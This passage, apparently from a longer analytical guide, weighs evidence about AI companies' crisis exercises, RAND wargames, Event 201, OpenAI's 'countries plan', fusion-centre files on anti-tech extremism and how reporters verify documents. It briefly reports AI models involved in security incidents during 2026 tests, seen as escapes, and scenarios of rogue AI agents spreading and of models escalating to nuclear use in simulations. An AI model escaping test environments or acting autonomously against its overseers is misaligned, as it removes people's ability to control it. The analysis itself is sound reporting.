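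Several outlets added some caution. Digital Trends conceded that planning doesn't prove a catastrophe will happen. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, and Entrepreneur quoted a security executive, Greg Notch, who dismissed that warning as "far-fetched." But all of the retellings rely on the same report for their information about the exercises.

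### Disaster, reputation, laws or routine?

Readers have drawn four conclusions from the story: the companies expect a disaster, they care more about reputation than safety, they want to write the laws that follow, and they are doing what every large organisation does. All four could be true at once, so a matrix that ranks them as competing explanations would be the wrong tool.

There is good evidence that many people in the industry expect a disaster, but it comes mostly from what they have said rather than from the exercises. A company might rehearse a crisis it thinks has a 2 per cent chance of happening, as Canada did with an American invasion. Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, had relayed similar fears from The Economist in March 2026. "Many" could still mean ten insiders out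 of 15 or ten out of 500, and nobody has defined a major event. If somebody defined one now, the forecast could be scored by October 2027, unlike most claims about what executives privately think.

*Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, draws the harshest conclusion, that the firms fear public anger more than the harm AI might do to people. It cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of the technology. A person can believe that and still work hard to prevent those bad things. The exercises are poor evidence for the broadcaster's conclusion because of a selection effect. A company that spent nine days rehearsing how to contain a runaway model and one day rehearsing what to tell Congress would probably make news for the one day. Better evidence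 would be a comparison of the staff and money behind each kind of preparation, or a record of players delaying a public warning to protect the company.

The wish to shape future laws has the most direct support, since Curi reports it outright. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) calls it the most revealing part of the story and points out that the industry could face demands to stop selling dangerous capabilities while arguing that only its own products can contain them. The proposals in Congress range from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory kill switch, which has some industry support. The evidence doesn't show which direction the companies want to push, because a company that wanted to block any pause would hold the same exercise as one that wanted strict licensing.

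AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further, arguing that executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from the harm AI does now. The private exercises are some evidence that this talk is more than a performance, because executives who didn't fear a disaster would have less reason to spend their own time rehearsing for one. The evidence is weak because insiders willingly told a reporter about their fears, and because a firm can worry about a bad cyberattack without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

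None of this is a hidden plan. It would be if, for example, the companies had agreed on the text of a bill, assigned lobbyists and money to push it through in the week after a disaster, and told lawmakers they had no such plan. Like the relocation file, an exercise is weak evidence of a hidden plan, because companies without one hold exercises too. Curi concedes that scenario planning is common, and Tom's Hardware also describes it as normal.

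### What the design gives away

The way an organisation builds an exercise can reveal more than the fact that it held one. The players take part in an inner game, while the sponsor, the designers and the bosses play an outer game, in which they try to influence the real decision that the exercise is supposed to inform. They do this by choosing the scenario, inviting the players and editing the final report.

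In the summer of 1941, for example, students at Japan's Total War Research Institute played out a war with the Allies and concluded that Japan could not win a long one. They presented this to the prime minister and his cabinet in late August. The army minister, Tojo Hideki, forbade them to make it public, became prime minister two months later and took Japan to war in December. Tojo's reaction was much better evidence of what Japan would do than the students' report, which alone might have led an American spy to predict peace.

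The scenarios leaders refuse to play can matter as much as the ones they play. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy gamed its operation and discounted the possibility that American carriers would appear on its fleet's flank, which is where they appeared. An observer of the game could have learned which danger the admirals didn't take seriously, though not where the carriers would be.

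| Design choice | What an outsider can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Which events the organisers think worth the time, and which they left out | How probable they think the event is |
| Players | Whose help they think they would need | Whether those people would act the same way in a real crisis |
| Options on the table | What the organisers are willing to discuss | What they would choose |
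| Objective given to the players | What the organisers wanted them to protect | What the players would protect if left alone |
| Changes afterwards | What the organisation will pay for | Whether it would have made the changes anyway |

An AI company might rehearse the escape of its own agents. If only lawyers, lobbyists and press officers attend, and none of them could switch a model off, the exercise isn't about containing agents. If the list of options includes a press conference and a Senate briefing but not pausing the company's own training, the organisers don't want people to practise that decision. If the company afterwards hires a night shift to watch its test systems, it has made a concrete commitment, which is firm evidence that it plans for an escape.

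The players' objective is easy to overlook, and a recent experiment with AI players suggests how much it can matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a bitter border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own agendas and avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

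League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell what caused the difference. In earlier simulations by Kenneth Payne, models used tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, but Payne's players also chose from a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's could write whatever they liked. Even so, the set-up probably did matter. If "a few" means three, and the runs are independent, a model that escalates 95 per cent of the time would stay peaceful in all three about once in 8,000 attempts. But a model that escalates half the time would stay peaceful in all three once in eight attempts, so the true rate of escalation could be almost anything below Payne's figure.

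Anyone who saw only the moves from the third version would conclude that the model was aggressive, when it may just have been following instructions. The same applies to human players. Executives whose briefing sheet says "protect the company's freedom to operate" will spend the exercise lobbying, whatever their own priorities are. An outsider should ask to see the briefing sheet before drawing conclusions from what players did.

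Exercises also build capability, whether or not the organisers intend it. In November 1944 the German field marshal Walter Model and his staff were running a war game about an American attack when news of a real one arrived. Within minutes, one of the generals taking part was sending real orders to his panzer division. Similarly, executives who have practised a briefing for Congress could give it the same afternoon.

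An organisation that expects outsiders to be watching can also stage an exercise to influence what they conclude. One way to check is to compare how its leaders treat this exercise with how they treat others. A chief executive who has skipped every crisis drill for three years, then spends a whole day at one that reaches the press within the week, may be attending in order to be seen.

### Exercises that anyone can read about

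Private crisis exercises look less strange next to the published ones. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that one centre at the American research organisation has run hundreds of simulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. After 52 runs of nine scenarios, Girven wrote for the centre that the goal was "not prediction but preparedness".

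*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario close to the one the companies fear. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players act as the president's senior national security advisers and have to respond without knowing who did it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible and are spreading around the world. Each game lasted two hours. Of the 50 seats, 17 went to current or former government officials and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

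The players' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they wanted to confront it, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. In two of the four games, they also asked for a ready-made plan for talking to the public, though they couldn't agree on whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines.

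That request weakens the case that the AI companies put reputation first. The players had government roles and no product to defend, yet some of them wanted to prepare for the public's reaction. In all four games, some players also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. Freedom Bunker describes this argument as commercially convenient for the industry, but it may also be correct.

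RAND set the game 12 to 18 months in the future because AI improves so quickly that the designers wanted to explore a crisis in the near term. A leaked page listing the period, a city and a number of dead would have looked like a forecast, or even a plan. The period they chose, late 2025 to early 2026, passed without the attack.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" comes even closer to the revolt in Curi's story. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, and ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players thought the campaign worked more because people already distrusted the government and AI firms than because its messages were convincing. The recommendations include retraining workers, getting credible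 safety commitments from the companies, and identifying more quickly who is behind a campaign. The last is what one would expect from players whose scenario had a foreign culprit. A company that wrote the same unrest as a domestic revolt would probably have made different recommendations.

The same caution applies to the whole series. RAND has also combined the results of 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. The games covered five scenarios, two of them about energy in Europe and Korea. The results are lists of what players wished they had, such as backup systems or a private channel to Beijing, and nobody has tested whether those things would work. Readers can at least see who funds the work, because RAND names its donors, several of whom also fund work on AI risk. RAND states that they have no influence on the findings.

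Government exercises can be more secretive than this. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, held the first joint government and industry simulation of a cyberattack on an AI system. As is standard practice, it didn't disclose the scenario. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours on the exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Palantir among those present. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents.

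| | RAND's four games, 2025 | CISA's exercise, 2024 | The companies' exercises, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Published | Withheld | An outline from unnamed sources |
| Players | Counted by type | Some organisations named | "Top executives" |
| Length | Two hours | Four hours | Unknown |
| Result | A published list of needs | Lessons for a playbook | Unknown |

Even a public agency keeps its scenario secret, so the companies' secrecy is hardly evidence of anything. The last row is more useful, because if the companies published what they changed after their exercises, outsiders could judge them on that without seeing the scenarios.

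### When people take an exercise for a plot

On 18 October 2019, 15 leaders from business, government and public health met in a New York hotel to work through an imaginary coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes the three-and-a-half-hour tabletop exercise, which the center held with the World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation before an audience of nearly 130. The players included the head of China's disease control agency and a former deputy director of the CIA. Within about three months of the exercise, a real coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan.

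Many people decided that the organisers had known the pandemic was coming. *Plandemic Revisited* recounts that *Plandemic*, a film released in May 2020, claimed that global elites had planned the virus to control the population. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists pandemic simulations among the possible reasons people came to believe that Bill Gates helped create COVID-19.

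Foresight is knowing that a certain kind of event happens, while foreknowledge is knowing that a particular event is about to happen. They are easy to tell apart before the event, because a person with foresight can't name the date, but they look alike afterwards because both leave behind a document that resembles what happened.

The exercise resembled the real pandemic because coronaviruses were already a known threat. Two of them, SARS and MERS, had caused deadly outbreaks, and scientists had warned that the family could produce a pandemic. That threat made a real coronavirus pandemic more likely and also led the designers to choose one for their scenario. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) therefore calls the timing neither coincidence nor conspiracy.

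Pandemic exercises were also common. British officials had secretly rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016. Johns Hopkins had run an exercise in 2018 about a virus released by terrorists, and the American health department spent much of 2019 rehearsing for an imaginary flu from China. Suppose that organisations around the world hold four large pandemic exercises a year at random times, and that one in four involves a coronavirus. There is then a 39 per cent chance that at least one coronavirus exercise falls in the six months before any given date.

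A match is even easier to find than that suggests, because people looked for one after the event. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists other grounds for the Gates theory, including a patent with three sixes in its title, a digital identity programme and a talk Gates gave in 2015. This resembles the case of the leaker with 200 files, but here the public did the searching and could pick from anything done by anyone connected with Gates.

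Some kinds of evidence can separate foresight from foreknowledge, and in this case they favour foresight.

- **Details that only an insider could know.** The imaginary virus came from pig farms in Brazil, according to Pearce (2019), in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*. In Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), the organisers said that the inputs to their model were unlike the real virus. The exercise's director, Eric Toner, told the author of Nautilus' *The good and bad news of a coronavirus pandemic model* that the model was "relatively crude" and meant only to start a discussion.
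- **Concealment.** Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) announced the exercise two months ahead. Three days before it, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) named the players and offered a livestream to anyone, though not of the discussions at the table.
- **What people did next.** Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) published seven recommendations in January, which governments and businesses mostly ignored.

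A sceptic can answer that plotters would change the details on purpose, much as Sadat left his pilots abroad. That is possible, and it makes the Brazilian pigs weaker evidence against a plot than they seem. But plotters could have rehearsed in private, and it's hard to see what they would gain from an audience of 130, so the publicity counts slightly against a plot.

The same suspicion has already arisen about AI, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all involved in security incidents during tests in 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that some sceptics doubt these were accidents, but it also gives a better explanation. All four companies had used the same contractor, Irregular, whose test environments had live internet access even though the models were told they were in a simulation. The companies then disclosed the incidents one at a time over seven weeks, which made one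 contractor's mistake look like a wave of escapes. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of such an accident, the chance of all four having one would be 1 in 160,000 if the accidents were independent, but 1 in 20 if they all came from one shared mistake.

Curi's article and RAND's scenario of 26 deaths in Los Angeles could show no more than foresight, though some people will call them proof of a plot if a large cyberattack does come in 2027. The same is true of insurance policies, backup systems and prewritten speeches, since anyone who fears an attack might prepare those. Evidence of foreknowledge would have to be tied to the particular attack, such as a scenario that described an unpublished software flaw months before attackers used it, or an executive who moved money out of one bank the day before it went down.

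## What have leaked and released files shown about hidden AI plans?

Curi's story about the AI companies' crisis exercises cited no documents. Reporters did have documents in two other cases from 2026, one involving records from OpenAI's early years and the other involving more than 1,000 pages from American police and intelligence agencies. These documents made it hard to deny that people had discussed or written certain things, but readers still disagree about what anyone had decided.

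### OpenAI's countries plan

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It described a 2017 idea called the "countries plan", which was to raise money for OpenAI by playing world powers against one another. OpenAI was then a small non-profit that needed far more money than its donors were giving.

Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who called the arrangement a "prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose, with invented scores, that two countries each score 0 if neither funds OpenAI and each lose 1 point if both do. If only one pays, it gains 3 points from having the technology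 to itself and the other loses 5. Each government does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and both lose a point. Clark also said the arrangement "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, told The New Yorker that the plan's supporters did not dispute the premise that they might be selling Vladimir Putin the most destructive technology ever invented. A junior researcher recalled thinking during a meeting about the plan that it was insane. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time and reports that the plan was popular with executives, who abandoned it only after employees discussed quitting. Futurism says the employees threatened to quit, which is a stronger claim because people can discuss leaving without telling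 their boss.

OpenAI replied that this was only high-level talk about what frameworks might encourage cooperation between nations, thereby conceding that its people did discuss some arrangement between nations. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A body funded by every major power could be a framework for cooperation if it shares the technology, or a protection racket if it sells to whoever most fears being left out. Staff could have left the same meeting with either impression.

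The countries plan belongs just above a brainstorm on the ladder of planning documents. It had a name, executives liked it, and it lasted several months, which is more than most brainstormed ideas get. But the published accounts mention no budget, date, person in charge or approach to a government. It was a proposal rather than a contingency plan, since nobody was preparing for an event. The ladder has no separate rung for a proposal that the people in charge like but haven't adopted.

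A draft letter to a foreign ministry would move the plan up the ladder, and board minutes authorising somebody to open talks would move it up further. It would move down if the records turned out to be one person's notes of a single meeting, or if the plan was the seventh of ten ideas for raising money. Filings in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show that in 2017 and 2018 its founders also discussed attaching it to Tesla and selling a cryptocurrency. They did neither, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

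The employees' reaction is the best evidence that the idea was serious. Suppose staff talk of quitting in response to 30 per cent of the alarming proposals their executives are really pursuing, and 3 per cent of loose ideas. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which would raise a reader's probability that executives were pursuing the plan from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. But OpenAI's staff may have been unusually quick to object. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says that some of the scientists most capable of building advanced AI were also the most frightened of it. If people like that would talk of quitting in response to 10 per cent of loose ideas, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability to 43 per cent. The probability that executives had adopted the plan would be lower still.

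Both of the named critics also have reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Clark left to co-found Anthropic, one of its main rivals, and Hedley led a campaign in 2025 against its conversion into a for-profit company. Records written in 2017 therefore matter a great deal, since a witness's memory of that year may have changed after nine years of quarrels. Their value depends on whether they are genuine and whether the reporters saw enough of the file around them.

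In a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the plan as a national security concern, along with Altman's later dealings in the Gulf. The Gulf money is weak evidence that the 2017 plan quietly continued, because AI companies that never had such a plan have taken Gulf money too. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for example, invested in Anthropic in 2025.

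Nobody seems to have adopted the countries plan, so it was not a hidden plan, but Hedley's account of how it ended is still troubling. Hedley thinks Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing employees than to the risk of causing a war between great powers. If he is right, an outsider trying to judge whether such an idea could come back would need to know whether the staff could still stop it. They still had great power over the company in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave to press the board to reinstate Altman.

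### The files on "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED published *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows*. Its reporter, Daniel Boguslaw, had gone through more than 1,000 unpublished pages from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres. Fusion centres are offices, created after the attacks of September 2001, where local, state and federal agencies pool their intelligence.

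Other outlets most often quoted a passage from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. Its analysts wrote that AI may create a "chaotic atmosphere" in the next five years, and that this may fuel large protests that turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". The second prediction depends on the first, so their probabilities multiply. If each "may" means a one-in-three chance, the analysts gave the unrest a one-in-nine chance.

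Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes analysts at a fusion centre in western Pennsylvania who thought foreign states, criminals or environmental extremists might target data centres. Riethmüller's *Internal documents* says the leaked files also cover demonstrations against Tesla, critical remarks at council and school meetings, and a non-profit group's video about the harms of data centres. They include a bulletin from SITE Intelligence, a private monitoring company, about a "neo-Luddite" chat server. Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages* says one user there reportedly called for violence against technology executives and power plants. It also says New York's term, "anti-tech violent extremism", does not appear in any public DHS or FBI guide.

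The most specific warning about data centres came from a bulletin by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police department. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published it on 1 June in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The bulletin is separate from WIRED's files, and Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* also distinguishes the two. The centre's analysts wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres, but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any in the Philadelphia area.

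Their evidence was mostly news articles and social media posts. Some people had posted about burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives. The bulletin also included a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), the analysts had "medium confidence" in the potential for physical or cyber threats. That confidence is oddly low, because nearly every large building could be attacked. The probability of an attack within a stated time would have been more useful, but the analysts didn't give one.

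Angry posts are poor indicators for the same reason that full car parks were in the KGB's programme. About seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre built near them, which would be 4.2 million people in a region of six million. Suppose one in 1,000 of those opponents has written online about burning down a data centre, including ten who are really planning to do it. Police who identified every such poster would have 4,200 names, and one in 420 would be a real plotter. The analysts went further and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech and assembly, as an indicator of violent extremism, although far more people engage in it than write about arson.

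### Were the pages leaked?

Tom's Hardware and Attack of the Fanboy call WIRED's pages leaked. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* calls them unpublished reports that WIRED obtained. Hedges, who interviewed Boguslaw, also calls them unpublished in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'* (2026). The word "leaked" therefore probably came from outlets retelling WIRED's story.

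Most of the pages more likely came from public-records requests. Boguslaw has also published fusion-centre bulletins about opponents of Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates, and 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* drew on similar bulletins obtained through such requests. This is an inference from how similar documents came out, and Boguslaw may have used both requests and leaks. He mentions confidential sources in a podcast interview, Unruly Subjects' *How Trump and Tech Elites Are Branding AI Resistance as Terrorism*, but he was discussing the companies' access to federal agencies.

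How documents become public affects which ones readers see. Unlike a leaker looking for the worst file, a records officer returns whatever matches the request, minus anything the law allows the agency to withhold. Someone who asks for reports on anti-tech extremism will therefore get many of them, without learning how much the agency wrote about other subjects. If every document were as long as Philadelphia's 13-page bulletin, 1,000 pages would hold about 77 documents, or roughly one for each fusion centre in the country. Only about three of the bulletin's 13 pages dealt with data centres.

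### A crackdown or a forecast?

Some readers think the files show that the government is planning a crackdown on AI's critics. They start from National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump signed in September 2025. Hedges writes that it tells the Justice Department to target anyone with anti-American, anti-Christian or anti-capitalist beliefs. The memorandum's wording is narrower. It lists such beliefs as common threads behind political violence, though an investigator could easily treat the beliefs themselves as grounds to investigate.

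Officials are acting on the memorandum. An article by Melinda Haas on Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* page calls it the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that local police accused a legal assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. The administration publicises its campaign against what it calls radical left terrorism, so none of this is hidden. If there is a hidden plan, it would be to extend that campaign to people who object to data centres.

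Leaked FBI files provide a precedent from outside AI. The Intercept's *American Dystopia* (2019) recounts that the FBI completed an internal assessment of "black identity extremists" in August 2017, and that the public first learned of the term that autumn, when someone leaked the document to Foreign Policy. In 2019 The Young Turks, an online news network, published leaked FBI strategy papers describing a programme called Iron Fist, which was to use undercover agents against the same category of people. Someone who had read only the 2017 assessment could not have known whether such a programme would follow.

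Companies have some influence over what the agencies worry about. Boguslaw says on the podcast that the investor Kevin O'Leary, who backs a data centre in Utah, publicly called the opposition a front for the Chinese Communist Party and said he had reported this to federal law enforcement. In November, Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. His sources think the designation would mainly serve to increase surveillance of critics. His main document is a 20-page report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, but that group has mostly campaigned for stricter rules on AI companies, so its report is weak evidence of what the companies want. A more ordinary reason to protect data centres is that hospitals and banks depend on some of them.

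Other readers think the analysts were doing routine forecasting. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, declined to discuss the Philadelphia bulletin but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't treat lawful speech as criminal. The analysts had some real violence to consider. Hedges mentions attacks on chief executives, and on the podcast Boguslaw discusses the Zizians, a small group of technologists who feared AI and whom police have linked to several killings. Boguslaw objects that this has nothing to do with people worried about their water and electricity bills.

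| Evidence | If analysts were only forecasting | If officials had decided on a crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings full of "may" and "likely", with no plot | Yes, nearly always | Often |
| Town meetings and a non-profit's video in the files | Often, given fusion centres' record | Yes |
| A label that appears in no public guide | Sometimes | Often |
| A presidential memorandum on left-wing violence | Yes, it existed already | Yes |
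| Orders to recruit informants among AI critics | Hardly ever | Yes, but none has come out |

The third row is slight evidence of a crackdown. The second would be stronger evidence if fusion centres didn't have such a long record of the same behaviour. Sledge and Biddle recount earlier warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reported that in early 2023 DHS analysts charting protests against a police training centre in Georgia used a bomb symbol for incidents that included superglue in card readers. Analysts do this whoever is president, so they probably don't need a secret order to do it to AI's critics.

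Civil-liberties groups find that record more worrying than a single order would be. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that reports of suspicious activity often describe vague or innocent behaviour and let officers see what they want to see. A 2022 study by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that fusion centres share information widely with little oversight. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin an attempt to demonise community opposition. Even Mauro Lubrano, a researcher on anti-technology extremism whose lecture fusion centres advertised to their staff, told WIRED that the violence should not become an excuse for silencing critics.

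Monitoring can also do harm without leading to a prosecution. Hindustan Times' *How ICE Is Weaponizing Social Media Against Its Critics*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, covers people who criticised the immigration agency ICE online. DHS asked Reddit to identify 11 accounts but withdrew the requests after Reddit objected. The reporters also found ten people who had fought attempts to identify them. Judges had upheld four of the subpoenas, the agency had abandoned three cases, and three were pending. Prosecutors had charged none of the ten. But agents visited one woman at home about four months after she wrote that ICE agents should be "put down like the dogs they are", and told her not to post like that again. She has since posted less. DHS says it investigates credible threats and denies trying to suppress speech.

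Boguslaw says on the podcast that fear, more than prosecution, is the government's biggest tool, and he warns against exaggerating the danger. If he is right, agencies could discourage opposition to data centres without anyone deciding on a crackdown, because people who read that police are collecting posts about them may stop posting.

The files are good evidence that agencies had begun to watch lawful opposition to AI, but weak evidence that anyone had decided to suppress it. They are mostly forecasts by analysts who have no authority to order arrests. The Flock bulletins went slightly further, because fusion centres used them to tell police to increase patrols around the cameras. Stronger evidence of a decision to suppress AI's critics would be a budget for informants, a list of groups to investigate, or a prosecutor's instruction that cited the new label. The same kind of records request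 might uncover such a document.

### What gets lost in quotation

Most people who read about these files saw only a sentence or two from them. A short quotation can make an ordinary plan look sinister or a passing remark look like a plan.

OpenAI's "super-assistant" memo, a strategy paper for the first half of 2025, is an ordinary plan. It became public as an exhibit in the American government's antitrust case against Google. The planners wrote that ChatGPT would become a super-assistant, "one that knows you" and could help with any task that a smart person with a computer could do. They wanted it to help with every part of people's lives, and their examples were finding a home, joining a gym, planning holidays, buying presents and keeping a calendar. If quoted without those examples, the memo could be mistaken for a surveillance programme.

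Unlike the countries plan, this one ranks high on the ladder. It had a period, a product and a team, and during 2025 OpenAI released its own web browser and an agent that could carry out tasks online. But the plan wasn't much of a secret, since the company advertised each product as it came out. A reader may still object to a company wanting to know so much about its users. The full memo supports that objection better than the short quotation does, because it shows that the planners intended the product to know its users and saw this as part of what would make it useful.

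Another sentence in the memo shows how easily readers can mistake a description for a promise. The planners wrote, "We don't rely on ads, giving us flexibility on what to build." A reader in 2025 could have concluded that OpenAI had decided against advertising, but in January 2026 the company announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The sentence was true when the planners wrote it, but it didn't commit OpenAI to staying ad-free.

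Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that in the summer of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used the phrase "once we all get into the bunker" while talking to a group of researchers. When one of them asked what he meant, Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going in would be optional. He reasoned that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its inventors in danger.

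Hao learned of this spoken remark from someone in the room, and her account mentions no site, architect or money, though "definitely going to build" by itself sounds like an operational plan. Two other people told her that Sutskever often talked about such a bunker. That makes it much more likely that he said it, and perhaps that he meant it, but barely more likely that OpenAI had agreed to pay for one. "We" could have meant the company, his own team or nobody in particular. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024.

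Some headline writers then added that the bunker was meant to protect scientists from a "rapture". A researcher had used that word when describing to Hao what Sutskever and others believed about AGI. Linking it to the bunker made a worry about governments sound like a religious prophecy.

A reader can guard against this by checking who said the quoted sentence, what question it answered, whether it was about the present or the future, and what came immediately after. Sutskever followed his remark about the bunker by saying it would be optional. Companies don't usually describe approved building projects that way, though someone who sincerely wanted a bunker might.

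### How reporters check a file

All of this assumes that the file is genuine. Reporters usually start by asking who could have had it and whether anyone who handled it had a reason to alter it. They also compare its layout, abbreviations and reference numbers with those of documents they already trust. For fusion centres, they have many documents to compare, because hackers who broke into a contractor in 2020 exposed hundreds of thousands of law enforcement records. The same archive would let researchers count how often earlier warnings about protesters were followed by violence.

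An independent second copy is even better evidence that a document is authentic. The 2023 DHS report with the bomb symbols first appeared on an anonymous X account, where anyone could have posted a fake. The Brennan Center then obtained the report through its own request. A forger would find it much harder to put a copy in the government's files than to post one online.

Some emails can be checked more precisely because many mail servers add a digital signature, calculated from the message with a secret key. Anyone can test the signature with the matching public key, and the test fails if any signed word has changed. In 2022, security experts working for The Washington Post used this method on about 129,000 emails from a copy of a laptop drive linked to Hunter Biden, the president's son. They verified nearly 22,000 but could not tell from the test whether the others were genuine. A valid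 signature also doesn't show that what the sender wrote was true.

Reporters also ask the organisation about the document. If it disputes what the document means but not that it exists, it has partly confirmed the document, as OpenAI did in its reply about the countries plan. Sergeant Gripp's reply was less helpful, because he explained what such bulletins are for without acknowledging this one. Reporters at The Philadelphia Inquirer told readers that they could not independently verify the bulletin. They could still examine it, because The Intercept had published it instead of only describing it, and they noticed that the section after Philadelphia's seemed to come from an organisation in Oregon.

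The papers on uranium from Niger show what can happen when governments skip these steps. They appeared to record a deal from 2000 in which Niger would sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium a year. An Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst soon suspected a forgery, because one of the accompanying papers described an absurd military alliance that included both Iraq and Iran, and it had the same odd-looking stamp as the uranium papers. President Bush still told Congress in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

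The United States gave the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, in February 2003. Jacques Baute, an inspector there, found errors in them within a few hours using an internet search engine. A letter dated October 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another letter referred to Niger's constitution of 1965, which was no longer in force. One had a receipt stamp dated earlier than the letter itself. On 7 March, 13 days before the invasion of Iraq began, the agency's director told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic.

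The forgery misled people partly because it reached them more than once. Italian intelligence drew on the forged documents in several reports to the CIA about the same deal, starting in October 2001. The Americans had not yet seen the documents, and when they did, the documents seemed to confirm what the CIA had already heard. They also fitted a real event, an Iraqi diplomat's visit to Niger in 1999. The White House conceded in July 2003 that the sentence should not have been in the president's speech. Britain said its claim rested on other intelligence, and an official review accepted this in 2004.

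A forger today could ask a chatbot who Niger's foreign minister was in October 2000, and would probably avoid all three of the mistakes Baute found. But checking the supposed sale against Niger's uranium production would work as well now as it did then. Niger produced about 3,000 tonnes of uranium a year, from mines run by French-led companies that had buyers for it. The sale would have taken about a sixth of that output, and investigators could have asked the companies whether that much was missing.

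## How do courts infer intent from internal files?

A judge can order an organisation to hand over the rest of the file that a suspicious document came from, and can make its executives explain the file under oath. A reporter with the same document can ask about it, but the organisation doesn't have to answer. Courts often end a case without deciding what anyone intended, but by then they may have seen evidence that no journalist could have obtained.

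### What a court can compel

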